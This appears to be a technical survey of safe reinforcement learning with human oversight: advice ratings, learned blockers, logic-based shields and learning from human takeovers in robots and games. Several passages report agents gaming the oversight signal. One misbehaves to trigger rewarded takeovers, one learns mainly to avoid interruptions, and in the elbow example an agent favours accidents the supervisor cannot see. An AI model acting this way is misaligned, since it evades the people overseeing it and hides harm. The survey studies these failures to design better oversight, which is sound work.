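An adviser's knowledge can be useful even when the adviser is unsure of it. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025), the adviser rates a square from −2 (bad) to +2 (good) and attaches an uncertainty u between 0 and 1. The program divides the remaining 1 − u between belief b that the square is good and disbelief d, with all of it going to belief at +2 and to disbelief at −2.

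The advice changes the agent's starting policy and leaves the reward as it was. If a move towards the square initially has probability p, the published rule for combining the two simplifies to

new p = p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × (1 − b))

If the agent has four equally likely moves, a rating of +2 with u at 0.5 raises the probability of moving towards the rated square from 25% to 40%, which becomes 35% after the program rescales the four probabilities to add up to 1. A rating of −2 with u at 0.2 lowers the probability to about 8%. The same rating with u at 0 lowers it to zero, so the agent never tries the move and cannot find out if the advice was wrong.

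Dagenais and David tested this on a frozen lake of 12 by 12 squares, a fifth of which were holes. Over 10,000 runs, an agent without advice reached the goal 698 times on average. The table shows how often agents with advice reached it.

| Uncertainty | Advice on 10% of squares | Advice on 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
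| 0.8 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

The improvements were not statistically significant when u was 0.6 or higher. When the advice was certain and covered 10% of the squares, the agent failed on 232 runs, so it fell into a hole at most 232 times. Good advice before training can therefore prevent many accidents during training.

However, the adviser was one of the researchers and knew the whole map. The experiment varied the stated uncertainty, so it measured how much less an expert's advice helps when the expert sounds unsure. It did not test whether admitting uncertainty limits the harm from wrong advice, which is the main reason to ask advisers how certain they are.

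### "More to the left"

People can often see that an action should go further to the left without knowing exactly how far. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network on such relative cues. Given a state and a proposed action, the network predicts a small correction. The program applies the correction and repeats the process with the new action until the action stops changing much. For example, if each correction turns a robot by up to 20 degrees, three can correct an error of 60 degrees.

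For a limited period during training, the network corrects the agent's actions on every second run. The agent learns from the results using the original reward, so a bad cue wastes training time but doesn't change what the agent is rewarded for.

In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 cues reduced the training needed by about a third. Rating actions as right or wrong took five times as many labels to achieve the same speed-up. For a four-legged robot finding its way around obstacles, 350 to 500 cues were enough, while the other methods took almost ten times as many ratings or only 50 to 100 demonstrated actions. Demonstrations probably had an advantage there because simply walking towards the goal worked well.

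Programs supplied the labels for these comparisons. In a separate test, the researchers gave 500 cues themselves in under 40 minutes, which was enough to train a policy in simulation. A real robot then used the policy to get through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

Schiavi and colleagues also used the network to correct finished policies. Here, its errors directly affect what the robot does. When they rotated the simulated robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, the collision rate rose from 2% to 24%, and 500 cues brought it down to 15%. But in a building with narrow corridors and doorways unlike those in training, the corrections raised the collision rate from 4% to 8% when the program limited them to 60 degrees, and to 21% when it allowed up to 180 degrees.

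## Blocking dangerous actions during training

An agent with good advice about where to explore can still do something dangerous once it gets there. A person can prevent this by checking each action before it reaches the environment and vetoing the dangerous ones. Training may take millions of steps, which is too many for a person to check, so in *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to take over the vetoes. They wanted an agent to learn a task without a single catastrophe, meaning any action that the person watching considers unacceptable even from a beginner.

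### From vetoes to a blocker

The method, human intervention reinforcement learning, has five steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the person judges it in the light of the current state.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of the usual reward.
3. The program records each state, each proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
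4. A neural network, the **blocker**, learns from these records to predict what the person would block.
5. Once the blocker predicts well on records it has not trained on, the person leaves. The blocker then checks every action for as long as the agent runs.

Missing a dangerous action leads to a catastrophe, while a needless block only slows learning, so Saunders and colleagues set the blocker to stop actions even when it was far from sure they were dangerous. Either the person fixed a replacement action in advance or the agent had to choose again, so the blocker did not have to work out safe alternatives. An agent could also learn from the safe actions a person substitutes, but this method used them only to prevent harm.

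Two of the researchers watched agents play slowed-down Atari games for 4.5 hours. The blocker then supervised 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose some:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | None |
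| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The blocked agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the blocker failed to prevent some deaths because the agent reached situations unlike the blocker's training examples. The death rate fell to a fiftieth of the original, but that still means about 100 deaths per million frames.

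A blocker can also protect agents other than the one it trained on. The Pong blocker stopped every catastrophe by several other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) reports a similar result on a robot, where one learned filter made a weak policy safer without interfering with a strong one.

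The chosen catastrophes were easy to prevent because the person could wait until the last moment to intervene and needed no skill at the game. Abel and colleagues had already pointed out that a fast car cannot stop at the last second, so a person would have to recognise the danger much earlier.

### How accurate the vetoes must be

A person can block well with approximate Q-values. Abel and colleagues considered someone whose estimate of every Q-value is off by at most beta. If this person blocks every action they rate more than 2 × beta below their top-rated action, they never block the best action, and every action they allow is at most 4 × beta worse than the best.

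On the first edge square of the cliff grid, going right is worth −2.71 and stepping down is worth −103.69. A person whose estimates are off by up to 25 points would still always block the step down. Abel and colleagues state the 4 × beta limit for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only one action at a time. Losses from many slightly bad actions can add up to as much as ten times that limit when gamma is 0.9.

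### Why penalties alone were not enough

The agents in these experiments received penalties as well as blocks. To test whether penalties alone would be enough, Saunders and colleagues trained other agents that a person blocked only at the start. After that, these agents could carry out catastrophic actions but received a large penalty for each one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best score any agent achieved in an episode, so no later gain could make up for it. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

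In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so a penalty could not outweigh the points an agent might gain afterwards. Clipping does not explain why the agent entered the forbidden zone in Pong. It might have done so because it chose its actions partly at random, or because it had forgotten the penalty. The researchers tested both explanations by counting how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophe with the randomness or the learning switched off.

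| Choice of action | Still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable | Yes | 0.079 |
| Partly random | No | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | No | 0 |

Removing the randomness alone raised the rate. Stopping the learning cut it to a quarter, which suggests that forgetting was the main cause. A neural network uses the same weights for every situation. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, its new experience contains no penalties, and updates meant for other situations can gradually erase what it learned about the zone. It then has to enter the zone again to relearn to avoid it. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30%.

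The test covers only one game and one learning algorithm. Continued training on old mistakes might keep a safety filter from forgetting them as the agent improves. *FAITH* (2026), a system for robots with many joints, stores early unsafe and nearly unsafe moves and keeps training its filter on them for this purpose.

### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimated how long a person has to watch before the blocker can take over:

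time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the untrained agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes. The total human time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

After 200,000 frames, the agent attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the person had started with an agent like that, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. Labelling eight times faster, at 0.1 seconds per observation, would still take two weeks. So the safer an agent already is, the more human time it takes to train a blocker for it. Dangers that appear late in training also require a lot of human time. The researchers estimated that an agent might need 100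 million frames to reach every room with a ledge in Montezuma's Revenge, which a person would need at least a year to watch.

One way to save people's time is to have the agent look for dangerous actions while a person is there to block them. Another is to have it ask for help only when help might matter. In *Parenting autonomous agents for AI Safety*, from the AI company Faculty, the agent hands the decision to a person when it finds its surroundings unfamiliar. Faculty tested this only in five small grid worlds and left open whether it uses people's time efficiently enough to be practical. The agent must also recognise every unfamiliar danger, because nobody is watching unless it asks for help. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to step in during a robot's practice, but keeps a person as a backup.

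### Shields built from rules

An engineer who can state in advance what must never happen can block actions without collecting any labels. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) used a program to compute a **shield**, which permits an action only if the agent can keep obeying a given rule afterwards. The engineer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds", and supplies a simplified model of the environment. The model can omit anything irrelevant to the rule, but it must include every relevant thing that could happen.

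One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off 0 to 1 litre per second. After each change, the valve has to keep its new setting for three seconds. In the worst case, opening the valve adds 6 litres before the agent can close it again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Closing it can drain up to 3 litres before the agent can reopen it, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

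The program finds such limits by working backwards. It marks every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which the environment could force a violation whatever the agent did, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that could lead into a marked state. It can therefore make a car brake long before the edge of a cliff, unlike a person who reacts at the last moment.

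If the real environment stays within the model, the agent never breaks the rule, however little it has learned. The shield also never blocks an action that it could safely allow. But if the pipe sometimes delivered 3 litres per second, more than the model allows, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 and flood the room. A shield also doesn't guard against dangers that the rule omits.

In a driving simulation, the shielded agent never hit a wall, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also never crashed in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), where unshielded agents in all but one environment still reached unsafe states after training.

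### Choosing an acceptable risk

Often no action is completely safe. For example, another aircraft could swerve into a delivery drone whatever the drone does. The shield then needs a limit on risk as well as a rule. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a program that lets the user set both in a few lines of code. The program calculates the risk of an action as the chance of breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. It blocks every action whose risk is above the limit. If no actions are left, it allows the least risky one.

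They tested this on an icy grid beside lava, where the agent had a 10% chance of slipping sideways. With limits of 1% and 0.1%, the agents kept their distance from the lava, fell in only a few times and soon earned high rewards. An agent without a shield also learned to reach the goal reasonably well, but it fell in throughout training.

A shield can also keep the cliff robot off the windy edge, which hints could not do. Gusts blow the robot off each edge square in 0.5% of visits, so a shield with a risk limit of 0.1% blocks those squares, and the robot takes the detour whatever its reward. A limit of 0.6% would allow each edge square, but the route crosses two of them, so the whole run has a risk of about 1%. Anyone setting a limit needs to know that it applies to each decision separately. The 2025 review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a clear downside of the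 usual design. Shields that count past risks avoid the problem but tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

People can read and change each part of such a shield. Pranger and Könighofer's tool writes its models of grid worlds as readable text, and users can raise the limit to make the shield more permissive or lower it to make the shield stricter. Researchers have also let people adjust a shield by stating preferences instead of setting a number. For shields too large to read, *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generates small decision trees that explain why an action is forbidden. The blocker from the Atari experiments has no comparable features because its rule exists only in a network's weights.

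Large problems remain an obstacle. Pranger and Könighofer's tool lists every state, which restricts it to small problems. According to the 2025 review, the best methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

An engineer may know that gusts occur without knowing how often. Counting them gives an unreliable estimate when the sample is small. If the robot visits an edge square 100 times, there is a 61% chance that it meets no gust. In that case, a shield that relies on the observed frequency would treat the square as perfectly safe.

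*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each frequency with a range that probably contains the true value, and builds the shield for the worst case in that range. After 100 visits without a gust, a 95% range for that single probability reaches 3.6%, so a shield with a limit of 0.1% keeps the square closed. It would open the square only after about 3,700 visits without a gust. The shield also tracks how much risk the agent may still take over the whole run, which prevents it from taking a small risk again and again.

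The tests of the shields covered two versions each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state and an overall confidence of 95%. Shields based on observed frequencies often missed the required level of safety when the number of samples was small or moderate. The worst-case shields met it whenever the program could build one, although with very little data it sometimes could not. More data made these shields less restrictive and raised the agents' rewards. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a small risk, so the proof is better evidence than the measurements.

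The samples came from a simulator, where trying a dangerous action does no harm. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the shield while the agent explores. Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the agent may never gather the data that would show it is acceptable. An optimistic shield uses the 10% estimate and allows the action, which yields data, but the true risk may exceed the limit. The person in charge has to decide how much danger to accept early in training to get a better shield later.

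For robots with cameras and many joints, nobody can list all the states, so engineers use approximate shields and give up the guarantee. *FAITH* trains its filter as a neural network and states that its safety theorem does not cover the network. *CarryOn* (2026), which uses geometric checks to keep simulated robot arms from touching hands and obstacles, shows how much risk can remain. A policy trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations still had violations in 52.6% of episodes. With another policy, the geometric shield reduced the rate to 17.2%, compared with 42.0% for a competing shield. But the robot finished its task without a violation in only 14.8% of episodes, up from 12.3%.

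### Taking the shield away

Whether an agent stays safe without its shield depends on what it learned from the blocked actions. Suppose the cliff robot trains with a shield that blocks "down" on the first edge square, and every Q-value starts at 0.

| What happens when "down" is blocked | Learned value of "down" | First move without the shield |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can choose only from a list of safe actions | 0, because it never tries "down" | Down, off the cliff |
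| The shield moves the robot right, and the robot credits the result to "down" | −2.71, the same as "right" | Right or down, whichever way the tie falls |
| The robot stays where it is and loses 200 points | −202.4 | Right |

In the first two cases, the robot behaves perfectly as long as the shield is on, so nobody would notice the problem. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may come to depend on its filter in this way and perform badly without it.

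Penalties prepare an agent better, but it can forget what it learned from them. The penalised Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 episodes while it continued learning. It made no attempts when the researchers stopped both its learning and its random choices, so a frozen policy may be safe on its own when the danger is as simple as a forbidden strip of the screen. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after training even if the agent received penalties. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) likewise states that guarantees apply to the filtered actions and not to the underlying policy.

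Keeping the shield does not have to make the agent worse at its task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained and deployed with the same filter can eventually perform as well as any safe policy, if the filter stops every violation and blocks nothing unnecessarily. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), policies trained this way learned to avoid actions the filter would override. Changing the filter after training would remove the conditions they had adapted to.

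*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests lifting the shield gradually as the agent learns its own safety limits. This would give the agent practice in states the shield had kept it out of, but it would also bring back some of the danger. Engineers should therefore remove the shield in a simulator first and count the dangerous actions the agent attempts without it.

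## Learning from moments when a person takes over

A person who takes over from the agent both stops a dangerous action and shows the agent what to do instead, whereas a blocker only stops the action. Suppose a self-driving car is drifting towards the edge of the road and its policy's next action is to steer further right. The person grabs the wheel, steers left for two seconds and lets go. The program now has a record of when the person stepped in, the action they rejected, the actions they took and where the car went.

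Different algorithms learn from different parts of this record. The same two seconds of data can serve as an example to copy, extra experience, a comparison between two actions, a penalty, or a hint about where to explore. Some of these uses work worst when the person steers badly, and others when the person steps in late or isn't paying attention.

### An example to copy

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict what a person did in each state of a recording. Its weakness is that good recordings contain few mistakes and therefore few recoveries. Suppose a cloned policy makes an error on one step in 1,000 and then never returns to the recorded states. On average, it will spend about 5 steps off course in an episode of 100 steps, and about 19 in an episode of 200. If it could recover at once, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

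In DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, the learner acts and an expert says what they would have done in the states it reaches. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) objected that the expert then has to supply actions without being fully in control, which can make training less safe. The machine also seems to respond late to the expert's commands, which probably makes those commands worse.

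In HG-DAgger, the person watches, takes full control when they see fit and later hands it back. The program adds the person's actions to the training examples and retrains the policy. It also learns a limit on the policy's uncertainty, which helps predict where the trained policy will do badly. In simulated and real driving, HG-DAgger did better than DAgger and behavioural cloning.

Copying works only if the person's actions are worth copying. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation.

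### Extra experience for the agent

HIL-SERL keeps the person's actions, but the agent evaluates them by their results. Luo, Xu and colleagues used it to train robot arms directly in the real world (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, 2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025). The reward is 1 when a classifier recognises success in the camera images, and 0 otherwise.

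The program keeps two replay buffers, which store past steps for the algorithm to learn from repeatedly. One starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the other holds the agent's practice. Steps where a person takes over go into both. Each training batch takes half its steps from each buffer, so the person's actions are overrepresented in training. For example, with 1,000 demonstration steps, 1,000 takeover steps and 8,000 steps by the agent, takeovers make up 10% of the experience but about 31% of each batch.

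For comparison, the researchers trained HG-DAgger on the same number of episodes, with a similar amount of correction. They then tested each policy 100 times without help.

| Task | Hours of HIL-SERL training | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 | 41% | 100% |
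| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up a USB plug and inserting it | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt on pulleys | 6 | 2% | 100% |

HIL-SERL also reached 100% success on the other tasks, which included assembling a shelf and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Its policies took 5.4 seconds per task on average, compared with 9.6 for policies trained by imitation. Discounting makes a reward worth more the sooner it is earned, which favours fast policies, while imitation gives a policy no incentive to be faster than its teacher.

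Takeovers mattered more on some tasks than others. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. The Jenga robot learned from demonstrations and practice alone, because a person can't usefully correct a whip in mid-air. Corrections seem to help most when the robot has to keep adjusting its movements.

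A robot that succeeds in all 100 trials could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%. The researchers trained the robot on delicate computer parts without damaging them, but they relied partly on a controller that limited the arm's movements, and they did not count near misses.

They also warn that long takeovers ending in success can make the critic too optimistic. Suppose a person finishes a task in three steps from some state. With gamma at 0.9, the state's estimated value would be 0.81. If the agent could finish from there only one time in ten, the state's true value for the agent would be about 0.08. Short corrections followed by a return of control make the critic's estimates better reflect what the agent can do.

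### The better of two actions

A takeover also reveals that the person preferred one action to another in the same state. Proxy value propagation (PVP), which Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, describe, trains a critic on these comparisons without any task reward. On each step under human control, it minimises

(Q(s, person's action) − 1)² + (Q(s, agent's action) + 1)²

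This pulls the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the rejected action towards −1. The algorithm then updates every step in the usual way, but with a reward of zero. With gamma at 0.9, an action that leads to a state with a value of +1 gets a value of 0.9, and the action before it gets 0.81. A few labels therefore affect the agent's choices in states where nobody intervened.

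A simpler scheme, which rewards the person's actions with +1 and penalises the agent's rejected actions with −1, fails because the environment never carries out the rejected actions. Without the resulting state, the program cannot complete the update for the penalty, so only the +1 remains. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the agent learned to misbehave constantly, because misbehaving triggered takeovers, which earned the reward.

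HACO, an earlier system from the same research group, handles this problem with an explicit cost. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, also train the critic to value the person's action above the agent's. A second critic adds up the expected cost of future takeovers, and the policy maximises the first value minus the second. The cost applies only to the first step of a takeover:

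cost = 1 − cosine of the angle between the agent's action and the person's action

If the agent steers fully right and the person fully left, the cosine is −1 and the cost is 2. If both steer left, the cost is 0, even if the person steers harder.

Two tests show why the cost takes this form. Without any cost, the car drove straight for the edge of the road, where a person had always taken over during training. With a fixed cost of 1 per takeover, it never left the starting point. Li and colleagues explain that people often step in late, when the agent may already be correcting its mistake, so a fixed cost can punish the right action. Both cars had a success rate of zero, but each test was run only once.

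In the main experiment, a person used a steering wheel to supervise a simulated car among traffic and obstacles. Training took about 50 minutes, and the person controlled 8,316 of the 30,000 steps. SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained without human help and was penalized for collisions.

| Method | Practice steps | Collisions in training | Collisions per 1,000 practice steps | Success in test drives | Collisions per test drive |
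|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 2.8 | 82% | 0.73 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 0.8 | 4% | 2.38 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% | 0.79 |

HACO's car learned to drive as well as SAC's with about a ninetieth of the collisions. Most of that difference comes from HACO needing far fewer training steps, since its collision rate per step was still about a third of SAC's. SAC's average rate also includes a long period after its car had learned to drive, so the difference in rates was probably larger early in training.

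HACO made training safer, but in test drives without a person to help, its car collided about as often as SAC's and about five times as often as the human expert, who averaged 0.16 collisions. The car also drove slowly and often gave way, which Li and colleagues attribute to the expert usually slowing it down to rescue it.

PVP has no separate penalty for takeovers. Peng and colleagues report that PVP learned faster than a standard algorithm in four environments, including the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, and that users found it easier to work with than other takeover methods.

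### A penalty for the step before

RLIF bases its reward only on when a person takes over, not on how well they correct the mistake, because spotting a mistake takes less skill than correcting it. The last step before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that makes a takeover certain two steps later has a value of −0.9, so the agent learns to avoid trouble before it becomes urgent. The person's actions still go into the replay buffer, but the agent does not have to copy them.

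Luo and colleagues tested this with programs that gave deliberately poor corrections. In one version, the program usually took over when its action was clearly better than the agent's, according to a separate estimate of value. In another, it took over at random. A score of 100 represents expert performance.

| Task | Score of the correcting program | RLIF, informative timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
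|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

When the timing of the corrections was informative, the agents far outperformed the programs that corrected them. A poorer estimate of value made the timing less informative and the trained policies worse. With a real person supervising, a robot arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it succeeded in every test. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate.

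A theorem in *RLIF* limits how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. It assumes that neither the way the person acts nor the standard by which they judge the agent would itself provoke a takeover. The shortfall is then at most that of the better of these two policies, plus

delta × epsilon / (1 − gamma)

Delta is the loss the person tolerates before stepping in, and epsilon measures how often the agent departs from the person's choices. Small mistakes that the person lets pass can add up. If delta is 0.1, epsilon is 0.2 and gamma is 0.99, the extra loss can reach 2.

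### When nobody is watching

A penalty for being interrupted is equivalent to a penalty for failure only if the person sees every failure coming. Suppose a robot can knock over a glass with its gripper, which the person can see clearly, or with its elbow, which the person can hardly see. The person steps in before 90% of the gripper accidents and 10% of the elbow accidents. With a penalty of 1 per interruption, the average penalties are 0.9 and 0.1, so an agent that must choose between the two movements learns to use its elbow. It can learn this without any notion of a supervisor, because the reward does not measure whether the glass falls.

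Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) encountered both sides of this problem in *GAINS*. When they trained a simulated robot to open a cabinet with RLIF's original reward, the robot did well for the first 3,000 steps, then rapidly got worse. They concluded that it had mainly learned to avoid takeovers. An agent that does nothing useful still earns the maximum reward of 0 if nobody takes over, much like HACO's parked car. Adding a reward for success prevented the decline. Even with this reward, RLIF did poorly when a real robot had to insert a USB plug. Zhang and colleagues think this was because the operator could not see the plug well enough to step in at the right time.

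A reward for success does not fully solve the elbow problem, because the robot can succeed at its task and still break the glass. The program needs another way to detect the damage, such as a force sensor. HACO and PVP also depend on the person paying attention. Peng and colleagues treat the lack of a takeover as a sign that the agent is doing what the person wants, but it could equally mean that the person is tired.

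A falling number of takeovers is weak evidence that an agent has become safer. Testing the agent without human help gives better evidence. In their real-world experiments, Zhang and colleagues counted every episode with a takeover as a failure, so that rescues could not raise the success rate.

### How people step in

Most of these methods were designed around assumptions about people that nobody had checked closely. For *Q-OIL* (2026), Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues asked eight people with experience of remote-controlled robots to supervise a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them. The researchers also trained a strong agent for each task and used its critic to estimate how good each state and action was.

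RLIF's simulated supervisor steps in when the agent's current action is bad. Real people instead waited until the robot seemed stuck. Just before they took over, the robot's actions were about as good as at other times, but it had made less progress over the preceding steps.

A simple rule based on stalled progress predicted takeovers better than a rule based on bad actions, but neither was accurate. The progress rule flagged 61% of the steps on which people intervened, but only 17.5% of the steps it flagged were real interventions. The figures for the bad-action rule were 45% and 11.4%. Participants were supposed to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, in a simulation where nothing could break, so the study provides little evidence about how people act when they are trying to prevent harm.

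The corrections were often poor. To measure them, Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the number of steps to the goal after a person's action by the number after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for takeovers and 1.91 for demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in.

Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the agent's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. By this measure, PVP's labels of +1 and −1 would be reversed in at least 30% of them. Some corrections also followed a different strategy, such as grasping an object from the other side, which makes it harder for an agent to learn by copying them. However, the measure counts only steps to the goal, so a person who took a longer route for safety would also score worse.

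To study when people intervene, Zhang and colleagues collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 tasks. They asked two operators to watch each video five times and mark when they would intervene. More than half the marks differed by over 10 frames, a third of a second at 30 frames per second. For the less consistent operator, 39% differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames, or over 3.3 seconds.

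If a robot makes ten decisions a second, a 10-frame difference shifts RLIF's penalty by about three decisions, and a 100-frame difference shifts it by about 33. Marking a video is in some ways easier than supervising a moving robot, because the operator doesn't have to reach for the controls, but mistakes also have no consequences. Two operators are too few to show what is typical, but they do show that one person can judge the same failure differently on different viewings, so a fixed correction for reaction time cannot solve the problem.

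### Choosing by the worse outcomes

When people take over at inconsistent times, the same action in the same state may lead to a penalty on one day and success on another. An ordinary critic learns only the average of these outcomes. GAINS trains each of its critics to predict 25 quantiles of the return distribution, and the lowest quantiles describe how badly an action may turn out.

Suppose one action returns 10 with a probability of 60% and −1 otherwise, while another always returns 5. The first has the higher average, 5.6, but it averages only 1.2 over the worse half of its outcomes, compared with 5 for the second. GAINS samples several actions from its policy and picks the one with the highest average over the lowest 50% or 70% of outcomes, depending on the task, so it would choose the second action.

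The agents earned 10 points for success and lost 1 point for a safety violation or for the step before a takeover. Violations included leaving the work area, moving too fast and hitting the robot's own body. In the simulated tasks, people chose when to intervene, but trained programs supplied the corrections.

GAINS succeeded 94% of the time at arranging boxes, which Zhang and colleagues report as 44% above RLIF and 67% above HIL-SERL. The resulting policy committed no safety violations. When they removed the cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13.4% and the agents committed 28 more violations on average during training. In two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS exceeded 90% success within an hour.

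Removing another component, which adjusted the learning to the size of the success reward, reduced violations but cut success by 30.7%, because the agent became too cautious to finish.

GAINS also offers little protection against rare accidents. If an action gives a return of 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and −1 in the remaining case, the average over the worse half of cases is still 9.78. The designer would need a much larger penalty or a much stricter cut-off to keep the agent from choosing that action.

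### A bonus that stays put

Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded instead that even a clumsy takeover usually explores a more useful area than random movement, so their method, Q-OIL, makes the agent try similar actions for a while. Unlike HuGE, which used people's judgements to guide exploration without changing the reward, Q-OIL adds a bonus to every step under human control. This risks the same problem as PVP's discarded +1 reward.

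The problem arises because a critic passes value backwards. Suppose gamma is 0.9 and the bonus is 0.5. If the critic includes the bonus in its estimate for the takeover state, the previous action, which got the robot into difficulty and caused the takeover, gains 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the takeover lasts ten steps and the critic's estimate comes to include the bonus from every step, that action gains about 2.9, almost three times the reward for finishing the task.

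Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. Their targets are:

```
task critic:        reward         + gamma × task critic's value of the next state
optimistic critic:  reward + bonus + gamma × task critic's value of the next state
```

The policy follows the optimistic critic, so it favours the person's actions in states where a person took over. But both critics use the task critic to value the next state, and the task critic never receives a bonus, so the bonus does not raise the value of the action that led to the takeover. PVP has no such separation, so its label of +1 can add 0.9 to the value of that action.

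The bonus loses influence as takeovers become a smaller share of the stored experience, which can happen slowly. If a person controlled 2,000 of the first 10,000 steps and none afterwards, takeovers would still make up 10% of the experience at step 20,000. The policy also imitates the person's actions slightly throughout training.

In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a single-critic version failed when the bonus was large. Four people then supervised 48 runs with six methods. Q-OIL learned fastest, and HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. HIL-SERL had reached 100% success on harder tasks with hours of practice, so these runs show which method learns fastest but not which gives the best final policy.

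On three tasks with a real arm, Q-OIL had success rates 10% to 50% higher than the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. It also improved two-armed robots that started from a pretrained model. They put a bottle into the side pocket of a bag in 50% of trials and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70%, compared with 0% and 30% for a method with imitation but no bonus. The pouring test had only ten trials, and one person supervised the real-arm training. Teegavarapu and colleagues did not report safety violations, so the evidence concerns learning speed and effort.

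### Corrections an agent can outgrow

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to use a correction only while it is better than what the agent would do. It treats each takeover as a preference and pushes the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. The strength of the push is calculated from the critic's values for the person's action and the agent's current one, with the same formula that a reward model uses to predict a choice. If the person's action is worth 2 more, the strength is 0.88. It falls to 0.5 when the actions are equally good and to 0.12 when the agent's is worth 2 more. A network learns these strengths and keeps the push weak in states where nobody intervened.

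One task was to press a bell from above. Without the preferences, the robot tended to approach from the side, which was quick but could tip the bell over. However, the critic learns only from success at the task, so if a risky movement rings the bell as reliably as the safe one, the critic values both equally. The push towards the safe movement then weakens, even though the person's reason for the correction still holds. A correction made for safety therefore needs a safety term in the reward, or its effect may fade once the agent is good at the task.

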